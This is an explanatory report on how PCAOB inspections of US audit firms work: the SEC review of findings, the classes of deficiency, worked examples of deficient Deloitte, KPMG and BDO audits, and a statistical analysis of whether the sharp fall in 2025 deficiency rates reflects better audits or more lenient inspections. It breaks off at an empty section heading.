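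The firm has 30 days from receiving the final report to request an SEC review. During that time, the PCAOB cannot publish the report without the firm's consent. If the firm requests a review, the PCAOB normally withholds the disputed passages and publishes the rest. The SEC then has 30 days to decide whether to take the case, and it said in 2010 that it did not intend to grant requests routinely. If it takes the case, the PCAOB has 15 days to respond, and the SEC must decide within 75 days of accepting it. A full review can delay publication of the disputed passages by 135 days, or longer if the SEC extends its deadline for good cause.

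The SEC considers whether the PCAOB's assessment was "arbitrary and capricious" or otherwise inconsistent with the purposes of the Act. It does not decide afresh whether the auditor had enough evidence. The first part of the test comes from the courts, which use it to review government agencies' decisions. A finding can survive even if the SEC would have reached a different conclusion, so firms have a reason to make their full case to the PCAOB first. The SEC can let the finding stand, tell the PCAOB to revise it, or block its publication permanently. The firm cannot appeal the SEC's decision in court.

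The SEC also keeps its decisions secret unless it chooses otherwise, so outsiders must infer them from redactions. King & Spalding found several reports from 2024 and 2025 in which the PCAOB marked passages as redacted "pending resolution" of a request for SEC review. The PCAOB later reissued some of them with the passages restored, which suggests that the findings stood, perhaps in revised form. In a reissued report on one firm, Mancera, the passages were still redacted but no longer marked "pending", so Mancera probably won its request for review.

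A third report, on the firm GreerWalker, is harder to interpret. It is dated September 2025 and still had its original redactions in July 2026, about six months after the normal deadlines would have passed. King & Spalding thinks GreerWalker probably won too, although the SEC might have extended its review. The memo recommends that firms ask the SEC to have all references to redacted content removed, so that clients don't ask what used to be there. If the SEC agreed, even these clues would disappear. The secrecy has already added to suspicion about the unusually good results that the PCAOB published in 2026.

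A review by the SEC affects only what the PCAOB publishes. In a talk, an SEC official warned auditors that a firm must still deal with the gap in its audit during the review (Hamilton, 2010, *SEC Senior Official Advises Audit Firms*).

### What the client learns

In the published report, the PCAOB replaces each client's name with a letter and gives the client's industry, as in "Issuer A – Consumer Staples". It leaves out the industry if including it would reveal which company was audited.

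According to Davis Polk's *The PCAOB Urges Audit Committees to Ask Auditors Tough Questions*, the law prevents the PCAOB from telling even the company's own audit committee that its audit was deficient, and from requiring the auditor to tell it. The committee therefore depends on the auditor to disclose the deficiency voluntarily. The Center for Audit Quality suggests that committees ask their auditor to notify them of any comment form about their audit. A committee that doesn't ask could read about its own company in an inspection report without recognising it.

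### What inspectors cannot check

Inspectors have only the audit file and the company's public statements. They cannot ask the company for another invoice or search its books for a contract the auditor never saw.

The accounts may therefore be wrong even if the file looks complete, for example because managers gave the auditor a convincing forgery. Inspectors might spot the forgery if it conflicts with something else in the file or with the company's public statements, but otherwise they have little chance of finding it.

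Someone has to go back to the company and do the missing work to find out whether the accounts are right. The audit firm usually does this after inspectors find the gap.

### The firm's duty to repair its audit

Until new rules take effect on December 15, 2026, firms follow a version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901* that dates from 1983. A firm that discovers it left out a necessary procedure first assesses how much the omission affects its present ability to support its opinion. Its other tests or evidence from a later year's audit may make up for the gap. If the opinion no longer has enough support and people are still relying on it, the firm must promptly carry out the missing procedure or an adequate alternative. If it can do neither, it should consult its lawyer about what to do next.

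Under the new, stricter version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901*, a firm that lacked enough evidence for its opinion must either obtain the rest or act to stop people relying on its report. The standard generally treats people as relying on a report if it is in the company's most recent SEC filing of the relevant kind. The new version also covers opinions on ICFR, while the old one covers only the financial statements. It takes effect on the same day as QC 1000, the PCAOB's new quality control standard. The SEC approved the final amendments to QC 1000 in November, according to Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

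Firms have generally finished their corrective work by the time the inspection report comes out, according to the Center for Audit Quality. Inspectors may check a sample of this work. If a firm does not take appropriate action, the PCAOB can criticise its quality control or begin disciplinary proceedings.

### Issuer A: what was missing

The audit of Issuer A was one of the three deficient Deloitte audits in the 2025 inspection. The company is in consumer staples, a sector that includes food and household goods. Inspectors found deficiencies related to revenue in both the audit of its financial statements and the audit of its internal control over financial reporting (ICFR).

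The PCAOB found that Deloitte "did not identify and test any controls" over the accuracy of the prices used to record revenue at certain business units of Issuer A. A wrong price in a company's system makes the recorded revenue wrong for every sale that uses it. A company might guard against this by limiting who can change prices, or by having a manager compare the prices in the system with signed agreements. The PCAOB does not describe the controls at Issuer A. Because Deloitte tested no such controls at those units, it lacked evidence that the company would have caught a wrong price there, but it still gave an opinion on the company's internal control over financial reporting.

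The second deficiency followed from the first. Auditors also test the recorded figures directly, which is called substantive testing. They might compare each sale in a sample with the price agreement, the delivery record and the customer's payment. An auditor who has shown that the company's controls work can rely on them and test fewer sales. Deloitte had relied on controls in this way when it chose some of its sample sizes for one business unit. Because it had not tested any controls over prices, it had no grounds for relying on them to that extent, and inspectors concluded that the samples were too small.

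The audit risk formula shows how much difference this can make. Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and cautiously sets inherent risk at 100%. If tests of the controls justify a control risk of 30%, the detection risk can be as high as

5% / (100% × 30%) ≈ 17%

Without those tests, the auditor must set control risk at 100%, and the detection risk can be no higher than 5%.

Suppose also that the auditor wants to notice if 5% of sales have the wrong price. A random sample of *n* sales has a probability of about 0.95ⁿ of containing none of the wrong ones. The auditor therefore needs 35 sales to reduce the detection risk to 17%, and 59 to reduce it to 5%. An auditor who tested only 35 without checking the controls would have an audit risk of about 17%, more than three times the target. The PCAOB does not publish Deloitte's sample sizes. Auditors often use more complicated methods that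 account for the value of each sale, but the reasoning is the same.

An untested control does not always undermine the opinion on the accounts. At Issuer C, a financial company, Deloitte tested some controls over revenue but none over the accuracy of the contract dates those controls relied on. Inspectors criticised only the ICFR audit and reported no shortfall in Deloitte's direct testing of revenue.

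### Issuer A: what a repair would involve

To support its ICFR opinion, Deloitte would have to identify Issuer A's controls over the prices and test whether they were well designed and working on the date the opinion covers. That date had passed before the inspection began, so the firm would need evidence from that time, such as approval records and system logs of price changes. A manager's check that left no written record would be hard to test a year later.

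If the company had no adequate control over prices, and no other control made up for it, Deloitte would have to decide whether the gap was a material weakness. It could be one even if every recorded price was right. If it was, Deloitte would have to withdraw or revise its opinion on the company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR).

Deloitte could fix the problem with its sample in two ways. It could test whether the price controls worked throughout the period of the sales. If they did, the original sample may have been large enough. Or it could test more sales, another 24 in the example above. If those prices were all correct, the opinion on the accounts would now have the support it lacked when Deloitte signed it. If some were wrong, Deloitte would have to estimate the total error across the business unit, and the company would have to restate its accounts if the error was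 material.

The PCAOB's report on Deloitte has a category for audits in which the inspection led to a restatement or to a withdrawn or revised ICFR opinion. The PCAOB put none of the 2025 audits in that category, so the inspection had led to neither at Issuer A by the time the Board completed the report in May 2026. The PCAOB does not disclose what additional work Deloitte did on that audit or whether inspectors checked it. If Deloitte did go back to the company's records, it was judging whether its own signed opinion had been right, and it had an obvious interest in concluding that it had been.

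## What counts as a deficiency

The audit of Issuer A counted towards Deloitte's deficiency rate, although nobody had shown that the company's accounts were wrong. Accounting firms think that counting such audits makes their work look worse than it is. The PCAOB considers an unsupported opinion a serious failure even if the opinion turns out to be right.

### Parts I.A, I.B and I.C

Only Part I.A findings count towards the deficiency rate. They can concern the opinion on the financial statements, the opinion on ICFR, or both.

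Part I.B covers other breaches of the PCAOB's standards and rules. According to the PCAOB's 2025 report on BDO, the firm failed to tell the audit committee everything it should have in nine of the 29 audits inspected. In two of 22 audits, BDO's public audit report described procedures that the firm had not performed. Such misstatements do not affect the deficiency rate, because an auditor can misdescribe its work and still have enough evidence for its opinion.

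Part I.C covers independence. An auditor may not invest in its clients, for example, and a client's audit committee must approve the firm's services in advance. Inspectors found one KPMG client whose committee had not approved certain services. KPMG reported another 19 possible breaches over 12 months, seven of which were investments in audit clients. It said none had impaired its objectivity. The PCAOB warns against comparing these self-reported numbers between firms, since a firm that monitors its staff more closely may find more breaches.

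For more than a decade, the PCAOB published only the kind of finding that now appears in Part I.A. Firms learned about the lesser findings, but the public either never heard of them or read about them in summaries that did not name the firm. In June 2020 the PCAOB added Part I.B to its reports on the six largest firms and began to sort the Part I.A audits into three classes. J. Robert Brown, then a PCAOB board member, explained the changes to investors in *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a 2020 speech giving his own views.

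### The three classes within Part I.A

**Incorrect opinion** covers audits where the inspection led the company to restate materially wrong accounts, or led the firm to withdraw or revise its opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). BDO had one such audit in 2025, of a health care company called Issuer A. (Each report restarts its lettering, so this is not Deloitte's Issuer A.) The company planned to sell several business units and expected to lose money on them. For some groups of assets, it valued certain assets below zero, recorded a loss larger than the group's book value, or both. BDO failed to notice that the accounting rules did not allow this. It also tested the company's reviews of these valuations without noticing that the reviewers had not properly checked them against the rules. After the inspection, the company restated its accounts and reported a material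 weakness, and BDO changed its ICFR opinion to adverse.

An audit falls under **multiple deficiencies** when inspectors find more than one deficiency across the company's accounts, disclosures and important controls. Issuer A, an industrial company audited by KPMG, had contracts that bundled several goods or services. The company had to divide each contract's price among these items, which can affect when it may record the revenue. KPMG tested no controls over how the company identified the items, set the total price or divided it. KPMG also did not directly test the items, the division of the price, or the company's estimates of the parts of the price that could vary.

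**Single deficiency.** Inspectors found one deficiency, in one account, disclosure or important control. BDO's Issuer I, another health care company, based some of its revenue on its payroll costs. BDO used the company's payroll information to test that revenue but never tested whether the information was accurate.

The first class is narrower than its name suggests. If a company restates its accounts for reasons unrelated to the inspection, the PCAOB puts the audit in one of the other two classes. The first class also requires a material misstatement and a restatement, which excludes smaller corrections. Two KPMG clients made such corrections, one after the 2023 inspections and one after the 2024 inspections, by adjusting the earlier figures in a later filing.

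### Unsupported opinions and wrong opinions

Inspectors usually cannot tell from the file whether the accounts are wrong, though occasionally the accounts appear to be. When inspectors cannot tell, the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) explains in an appendix, a Part I.A finding means that investors could not rely on the opinion, when the company published it, for reasonable assurance that the accounts were free of material misstatement. The firm's later work may confirm the opinion or uncover an error, but neither result changes what the firm knew when it signed.

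Auditors tend to see deficiencies differently. In *Audit Quality Is More Complex Than One Board’s Inspection Data*, McGowan, who audited public companies at a Big Four firm for ten years before joining the Center for Audit Quality, describes an inspection of his team's work. Inspectors found that the team had lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. The team then collected more, and the opinion "stood without changes". He argues that such a deficiency is not in itself a sign of low audit quality.

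The PCAOB and McGowan can both be right about the facts. His team's opinion was correct, but the team had not done enough work to know that. Whether this matters depends on how much risk the missing work left, and one opinion surviving is weak evidence about that risk. Suppose again that 4 companies in 100 have materially misstated accounts, and that the auditor of all 100 checks nothing. If inspectors found all 100 audits deficient, the auditor could truthfully reply that 96% of its opinions had stood after further work, even though it had missed every misstatement.

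The PCAOB once used the term "audit failure" in inspection reports. Jay Hanson, one of its board members, objected that very few findings could be linked to a problem in the company's accounts, according to Going Concern, an accounting news site. The Center for Audit Quality agreed that the term could mislead. The PCAOB now puts these findings under the more accurate heading "Audits with Unsupported Opinions".

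### Missing paperwork

In 2012 some audit committees told the PCAOB that their auditors refused to discuss inspection results or played them down (Tysiac, 2012, *PCAOB gives audit committees guidance on inspections of audit firms*). The PCAOB responded with a guide that told committees to be skeptical of three explanations, the first of which was that a finding was "just a documentation problem" (Posner, *PCAOB Issues Advice to Audit Committees about the PCAOB Inspection Process*).

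When auditors call a deficiency a documentation problem, they mean that they did the work but forgot to write it down. The PCAOB answers that inspectors look for evidence of the work in the file and elsewhere, and that firms get a chance to describe anything they did not record. A finding means that the firm could not show it had done enough. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Offers Advice to Audit Committees on Inspections* quotes a statement rejecting the "mere documentation" label because "report findings are serious matters".

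The published reports mostly support the PCAOB on this point. The PCAOB puts simple filing lapses in Part I.B, such as a KPMG file that was completed late and another that lacked a letter from a foreign unit's management. KPMG and BDO had 18 Part I.A audits between them in 2025, and the PCAOB did not criticize the firm in any of its descriptions of them merely for failing to record something.

But the descriptions cannot show whether an auditor skipped a test or only failed to document it, because inspectors infer that a firm "did not test" something largely from the lack of a record. Under AS 1215, a spoken explanation alone is not enough, so an audit could still appear in Part I.A if the auditor did the test but wrote nothing down. Outsiders cannot know how often this happens. The rule is harsh on that auditor, but without it any auditor who skipped a test could claim to remember doing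 it.

Some investors also want less about paperwork in the reports. At an April 2026 meeting of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group, Ken Goldman, a former finance chief of Yahoo, suggested that the reports should better distinguish genuine errors from "paperwork issues". Diana Glassman of the investment manager Federated Hermes called the reports "very noisy", according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair addresses the board's credibility problem*. Parts I.A and I.B already make roughly the distinction Goldman wants, but the present format does not seem to make it clear.

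Another explanation on the 2012 list was that the firm had "addressed the criticisms in accordance with PCAOB standards". This can mean that the firm later did the missing work, or that it decided no more work was necessary and so disagrees with the inspectors. The PCAOB advised committees to ask which had happened.

### Whose judgment counts

The remaining explanation on the list was "a difference in professional judgment". Auditing standards require sufficient evidence but often let the auditor decide how much is enough, so a second auditor reading the file could reasonably disagree. The PCAOB says it does not report a deficiency when the auditor appears to have made a reasonable judgment.

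Some findings leave little room for this dispute. KPMG did no direct testing of some aspects of revenue at Issuer A, of deferred costs at Issuer C and of inventory values at Issuer E. A firm could argue that a test was unnecessary, but it can't defend a test it never did as a reasonable choice of method.

BDO's audit of Issuer F is a closer case. The company valued its investment in another business using forecasts, including forecasts of spending. BDO asked managers about the spending assumptions, checked one component of one of them, and compared some of them with the company's later forecasts. Inspectors concluded that this was too little. They may well have been right, since managers' answers and later forecasts both come from the people whose estimate the auditor is supposed to test. But BDO did do some work, so the finding depends on how much work inspectors consider enough.

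Cases like this may be more common than they used to be. The Center for Audit Quality said in 2024 that early inspections often found that part of an account had not been tested at all, but that inspectors now more often find some testing and want more. It attributes the change to better firms and more experienced inspectors. If that is right, a growing share of the findings depends on judgment. Inspectors do still find parts of accounts that were not tested, as in the three KPMG audits.

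Firms also complain that inspectors benefit from hindsight. Inspectors arrive months after the auditor signed, concentrate on a few areas, and can spend several weeks on them without facing the auditor's reporting deadline, all of which makes gaps easier to see. However, the most familiar form of hindsight, in which a bad outcome makes an earlier decision look careless, should have little influence because inspectors usually do not know whether the accounts were wrong.

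One way to reduce these disputes is to settle what a standard requires before the audit. On June 25, the PCAOB (2026) announced a consultation process for registered firms. A firm can ask how to interpret or apply the standards on auditing, quality control, ethics or independence, and the staff of the Office of the Chief Auditor will give an informal view. A firm that asks in advance whether a procedure is adequate should be less likely to find later that an inspector reads the standard differently.

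The office does not plan to publish the requests, though it may issue guidance on common questions. Public guidance would let investors and other firms see what the staff consider sufficient. If the staff told firms privately that a lighter procedure was enough, the number of deficiencies could fall without outsiders knowing why.

### One weak test and a collapsed audit

Each deficient audit counts once in the deficiency rate. KPMG's audit of Issuer A, in which the firm left several important aspects of revenue untested, therefore affects the rate as much as its audit of Issuer H, in which inspectors reported only that the firm tested no controls over the existence of certain inventory.

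The PCAOB's three classes partly indicate how severe an audit's deficiencies are. Within each class, the PCAOB also generally lists audits by how significant it considers their deficiencies. But the second and third classes differ only in whether an audit had multiple deficiencies or one, which is a poor guide to severity. At KPMG's Issuer G, a lender, the company's internal reviewers had not finished their planned checks of loan risk ratings, and KPMG failed to take this into account when it tested the related controls. The PCAOB placed that audit in the multiple-deficiency class. It placed BDO's audit of Issuer F in the single-deficiency class, although BDO had identified the investment involved as a significant risk.

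Brown described the classification as "relatively objective but modest". The PCAOB could grade each finding for severity, but inspectors would then have to make more of the judgments that firms already dispute. It would therefore be hard to satisfy firms that want both finer grades and less discretion for inspectors.

### Deficiencies only in the ICFR audit

In three of KPMG's eight Part I.A audits in 2025, inspectors found deficiencies only in the work on internal control. They reported no shortfall in the evidence for the accounts themselves. The firms reasonably argue that such a finding does not indicate that the company's published figures lacked support.

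The finding still concerns an opinion that the firm signed and investors received. An investor who cares only about last year's profit could ignore these deficiencies, but they matter to investors who rely on the ICFR opinion as a warning about future accounts.

Poor testing of controls can also weaken the audit of the accounts, as it did at Deloitte's Issuer A. At BDO's Issuer B, a financial company, inspectors found that BDO had tested too few loans because it relied on a control it had not fully tested. The PCAOB reported deficiencies in both the ICFR audit and the audit of the accounts. A deficiency reported only in the ICFR audit suggests that inspectors saw no such effect in the areas they reviewed.

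### Where inspectors spend their time

Critics also say that inspectors spend too much time on matters that pose little risk to investors. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, has some sympathy with this view. In April 2026 he compared the PCAOB to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, and said its main job was to prevent "crashes", meaning significant audit failures. He wants inspections to focus on key risks. For Coca-Cola, a client when he was an auditor at EY, he would have inspectors focus on income tax because it is the global company's riskiest area. He denied that this would make inspections less rigorous and said inspectors might review more files.

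Logothetis also wants inspectors to use the firms' own assessments to find risky clients and areas, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). In May the PCAOB announced an Inspections Modernization Council of outside experts. The topics for the council's summer meetings include how the PCAOB reports its findings, according to an August notice (PCAOB, 2026).

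The existing findings are not mostly about trivial areas. In seven of the 18 deficient audits at KPMG and BDO, at least one deficiency was in an area that the firm had marked as needing special attention because it carried a significant risk or a risk of fraud. An inspector who focused on each company's greatest risk might have passed over some of the other 11 audits.

One of those 11 was BDO's Issuer A, the only audit of the 18 in which the accounts proved materially wrong. The PCAOB does not say that BDO had marked the planned sales as a significant risk, though it does say this about risks in other audits in the same report. If BDO had not, inspectors guided by the firm's assessment would have had less reason to examine those sales. An auditor who underestimates a risk is likely to do too little work on it, and inspectors who rely on the same estimate may then miss the problem, though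 one case cannot show how often this would happen.

### The pressure to overturn findings

Some critics see problems with the PCAOB itself, beyond individual findings. Glover, Prawitt and Taylor (2009), in *Audit Standard Setting and Inspection for U.S. Public Companies*, called its approach to setting standards and inspecting audits "inefficient and dysfunctional". They blamed its early choices, incentives, composition and structure, and recommended fundamental change. Their article is a commentary and predates the 2020 changes to the reports, which affected what the PCAOB publishes but not its incentives or structure.

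In a July 2026 memo, the law firm King & Spalding told auditors that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings successfully. Its main reason is that the SEC has replaced most of the PCAOB's board while the inspection staff are largely the same, so the new board may be willing to overrule findings that the staff made under the old approach. The memo also quotes the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, who said a fresh look at inspections could "serve to avoid unnecessary inspection findings". King & Spalding infers that the regulators may think inspectors have been too rigid about individual audits and not concerned enough with real threats to audit quality.

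Inspectors can be wrong, and firms may have accepted some incorrect findings because they were reluctant to confront their regulator. If so, more challenges would make the published results more accurate. But the memo gives no example of a finding that was wrong on its merits, and it acknowledges that the SEC's standard of review has not changed. If firms start to win more often under the same standard, with findings of the same quality, the most likely reason is that the people applying the standard have changed.

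The firms and many investors also draw different lessons from the fact that most unsupported audit opinions turn out to be right. The Center for Audit Quality says investors have generally told it that they do not worry about deficiencies without restatements. In August 2026, it reported that 80% of the institutional investors it surveyed agreed that audit performance metrics "without sufficient context" are not adequate for judging a firm. Few people would disagree with that wording, and the result does not show that investors want fewer findings.

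Brown used the same fact to argue for more disclosure. Because a deficiency does not mean that a company's accounts are wrong, he thought it would do little harm to name the company in the inspection report. Its audit committee would be sure to hear about the problem, and its shareholders could take it into account when they vote. Audit firms would also have a stronger reason to avoid deficiencies. The weakness in his argument is that investors might forget this distinction and sell the shares of a company that had done nothing wrong.

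CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests a more modest remedy that requires no new rule. Audit committees could ask their auditor which findings the PCAOB dropped between the draft and the final report, and ask to see the comment forms and the firm's replies.

### Moving the threshold

The definition of a deficiency greatly affects the rate. The table shows the rates under four definitions for the same audits, based on the PCAOB's published findings for 2025.

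| Audits counted as deficient | KPMG, of 64 | BDO, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| All Part I.A audits (the published rate) | 8 (13%) | 10 (34%) |
| Excluding audits with a single deficiency | 7 (11%) | 5 (17%) |
| Excluding audits deficient only on ICFR | 5 (8%) | 9 (31%) |
| Incorrect opinions only | 0 (0%) | 1 (3%) |

What counts as a deficiency also affects how the firms compare. BDO's published rate is nearly three times KPMG's. It is about 1.6 times as high if single deficiencies don't count, and four times as high if deficiencies only in internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) don't count.

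A broader definition could raise the rates. If the PCAOB also counted the nine audits in which BDO failed to tell the audit committee something it should have, the firm would have between 10 and 19 deficient audits, a rate of 34% to 66%, depending on how many of the nine were already in Part I.A.

Readers would notice a change like that, because the PCAOB would have to announce a new definition. They would be less likely to notice if inspectors or the board applied the existing definition more leniently. In three of BDO's single-deficiency audits, Issuers F, G and H, the firm had done some relevant work, but inspectors judged it insufficient. Had they accepted that work, BDO would have had seven deficient audits and a rate of 24%, with no change in the audits themselves or in the published definition.

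The threshold for a deficiency can rise or fall. Fortune (2024) reported that the PCAOB had become stricter after Erica Williams became chair in 2022, and the SEC officials quoted by King & Spalding now want fewer unnecessary findings. The PCAOB could measure such shifts by giving inspectors a few old audit files each year without telling them the original result. If they found fewer deficiencies than the original inspectors did, the threshold would probably have risen.

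## Deficiency rates by firm and year, and the disputed fall in 2025

In 2025 inspectors found deficiencies in 20 of the 256 Big Four audits they reviewed (8%), down from 50 of 255 (20%) in 2024. The SEC was replacing most of the PCAOB's board during the same period, and people who follow the results disagree about whether the audits improved or the inspections became less strict.

### The record by inspection year

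The Big Four's deficiency rate fell gradually through the 2010s and then rose steeply, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*, which cites accountant Richard Palmer's analysis of fifteen years of inspections. The first table starts in 2020. The Big Four's figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and EY's figures for the same period come from EY's *Our commitment to audit quality* (2025).

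| Inspection year | Big Four | EY alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | – |
| 2021 | 16% | 21% |
| 2022 | 26% | 46% |
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

The 2025 rate is low, but not very different from the 2020 rate. Deloitte did slightly better in 2020, with 2 deficient audits out of 53 (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

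The PCAOB's staff published results for all firms in October 2026. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the rates for each type of firm in 2024 and 2025. The 2023 rates for those groups come from the PCAOB's March 2025 staff update.

| Firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
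| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Six largest US firms together | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected yearly | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms inspected every three years | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

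Some of the 2024 figures differ from those first published. The staff's early estimates were 39% for all firms and 56% for US firms inspected every three years. They also gave a combined figure of 61% for US and foreign firms that are inspected every three years and don't belong to the global networks.

The bottom row covers 780 audits at 143 firms in 2025. (Botic's totals of more than 880 audits and 200 firms seem to include the broker-dealer programme, whose 103 audits and 61 firms would bring the row's totals to 883 and 204.) The row counts every inspected audit equally, but the Big Four audit most of the market by value and accounted for only a third of the inspected audits, so the row is a poor guide to the deficiency rate for the typical dollar invested. For the firms inspected every three years, some of the movement in rates may come from different firms being inspected each year.

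Small differences between firms mean little. KPMG had five more deficient audits than Deloitte in 2025, which could easily be chance. BDO had deficiencies in 10 of 29 audits, which is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 20% to 53%, so its rate can't be distinguished from Grant Thornton's. The gap between those two firms and the Big Four is much too wide to be chance, although differences in their clients could explain part of it.

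Auditors of brokers and dealers do worse than any group of US firms in the table. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025 and in more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

Inspection results from other countries' regulators don't show the recent improvement seen in the US. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators surveys its members each year about their inspections of firms in the six largest global networks. The share of inspected audits with at least one finding fell from 47% in the 2014 survey to 26% in 2022, then rose to 34% in 2024 and 35% in 2025 (Accounting Today, *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*). Regulators in 52 jurisdictions contributed to the latest survey. They don't all choose audits or define findings in the same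 way, so the trend is more informative than the level, which is not comparable with the PCAOB's.

### Why rates rose after 2020

The PCAOB's staff link the rise in deficiency rates to the pandemic but have not published a breakdown of the causes. They credit the later recovery to changes at the firms, which required audit teams to spend part of the week together on site, gave junior staff more training, and increased supervision and review. These changes suggest that the PCAOB's staff saw remote work as part of the problem, presumably because new auditors learned less from colleagues and managers noticed fewer of their mistakes.

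The largest rise in the Big Four's deficiency rate, from 16% to 26%, came in 2022, the year Erica Williams became chair of the PCAOB and, according to Fortune, the regulator became stricter. Strictness may therefore have produced part of the earlier rise, just as leniency may have produced the 2025 fall.

Stricter inspection under Williams is unlikely to have produced the whole increase. The rate had already risen in 2021, before she arrived, and the jump in 2022 was uneven across firms. EY went from 12 deficient audits out of 56 to 25 out of 54, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB dings EY, other big firms in new inspections*. If inspectors reviewed about as many audits at each of the other three firms, those three had a combined rate of about 19% in 2022. A stricter regulator would probably have been stricter with all four firms, so most of EY's increase probably had a cause specific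 to EY. The same article reports that EY issued a "major mea culpa" after a failed attempt to split itself up.

### Revenue and internal control

Inspectors find deficiencies in revenue more often than in any other account, partly because they review it most often. By Ho and Flook's figures, 16 of the 39 deficient audits at the six largest firms in 2025 had a deficiency in revenue. Inspectors reviewed revenue in 227 audits at these firms and found revenue deficiencies in 8 of the 185 at the Big Four (4%) and 8 of the 42 at BDO and Grant Thornton (19%). They also repeatedly find deficiencies in inventory, acquisitions of other businesses, goodwill and long-lived assets such as factories.

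Inspectors find even more problems in auditors' testing of companies' internal controls. The PCAOB lists how many times it cites each auditing standard in its findings at each firm. At EY in 2024, 54 of the 86 citations were to AS 2201, the standard for auditing internal control over financial reporting. In 13 of the 18 deficient audits, EY had chosen a control to test but had not tested its design or operation well enough. In 10, it had not properly checked the data the company used to operate a control.

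One of EY's deficient audits from 2025 involved both problems. The client, a consumer company, gave customers sales incentives, which reduced its revenue, and had to estimate how much it still owed them. Its managers reviewed these estimates and the budgets behind them. EY selected that review as a control to test, but did not evaluate what the managers did to decide whether the budgets were reasonable. It also did not test any controls over the accuracy of certain data the managers used. EY had identified a fraud risk in this area.

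Controls like this are hard to audit because they depend on a manager's judgment, and a signature shows only that someone looked at the spreadsheet. To show that the review would have caught an error, the auditor has to find out what the manager compared, how big a difference would have prompted a question, and whether the numbers in the spreadsheet were right to begin with.

A similar weakness appears in the direct testing of accounts. At BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025, the two most common deficiencies were insufficient testing of estimates and of the data or reports that the auditor used as evidence, such as the payroll information at BDO's Issuer I. Revenue also had the most deficiencies of any area in broker-dealer audits, according to King & Spalding.

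### Kramer's test

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, argued in a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the 2025 fall in deficiency rates is suspicious. He put the odds that random variation explains the improvement at 1 in 6,000 for EY and 1 in 14,000 for the Big Four together. He had an AI model, Claude, do the calculation and checked it himself. The post doesn't show the calculation, but readers can redo it from the published counts.

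The usual test supposes that an inspected audit had the same chance of being deficient in both years, and asks how often a fall at least as large as the real one would then occur. With rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ audits, and a rate of *p* in the two samples combined, the size of the fall in standard errors is

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

EY's deficiency rate fell from 28.1% (18 of 64 audits) to 4.7% (3 of 64), a drop of 23.4 percentage points. The standard error of that drop, calculated from the combined rate of 16.4% (21 of 128), is 6.5 points, so the drop is 3.58 standard errors. If the underlying rate had not changed, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 1 time in 5,800. The Big Four's combined rate fell from 50 of 255 audits to 20 of 256. That drop is 3.88 standard errors and would occur by chance about 1 time in 19,000.

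The formula is an approximation that is less accurate when counts are small. Fisher's exact test avoids the problem by counting all the ways the deficient audits could have been split between the two years. It gives 1 in 3,600 for EY and 1 in 13,500 for the Big Four, so Kramer's arithmetic is about right.

Kramer's odds of 1 in 3,600 depend on some assumptions that make the fall look more unusual than it was. For example, he singled out EY because its fall was the largest of four, but his calculation treats EY as if he had chosen it before seeing the results. A simple correction multiplies the probability by four, which gives 1 in 900.

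The test also treats audits as independent, but audits at one firm share software, training and a methodology. If a firm's standard template omits a step in testing controls, dozens of audits may have the same gap, and correcting the template may fix them all. Inspectors also work in teams and presumably discuss what they will accept. If such links doubled the variance of the difference between the two years, the odds for the Big Four would go from 1 in 19,000 to about 1 in 330.

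The two samples are not random. Both included 59 integrated audits out of EY's 64, but inspectors may still have picked companies that were easier to audit in 2025. The test can't separate the effect of that choice from a difference in audit quality.

Even with generous allowances for all this, luck alone is a poor explanation for the fall. At this point Kramer reasonably concludes only that something changed, which could have been the audits, the inspection method or the regulator's attitude.

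### Was the fall too steep?

Kramer accepts that the firms were improving, but thinks they could not have improved this much. If the trend from 2022 to 2024 had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been 17% in 2025. Extending only the trend from 2023 to 2024 gives 14%. He calls the actual figure of 8% "improbable", because he would expect progress to slow as the rate approaches zero.

This part of his argument is weaker. A line through two points depends heavily on the sampling error in both, and extending it another year magnifies that error. The 14% projection differs from the actual rate by about 6 percentage points, which is unremarkable because the standard error of that difference is also about 6 points. The 17% projection is steadier because it uses three years. It differs from the actual rate by a little over two standard errors, if the 2022 sample was about as large as the 2023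 one. A gap that large is somewhat surprising, but its probability is far higher than 1 in 14,000.

EY accounts for half of the 2025 fall in deficient audits, 15 of the 30. The other three firms together went from 32 deficient audits in 191 (17%) to 17 in 192 (9%), and a fall of that size would occur by chance about once in 100 tries. An explanation therefore has to account for a dramatic improvement at EY and moderate improvements at the other three firms, rather than the "massive improvements in audit approach across all four firms simultaneously" that Kramer also describes.

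### Pressure on the regulator

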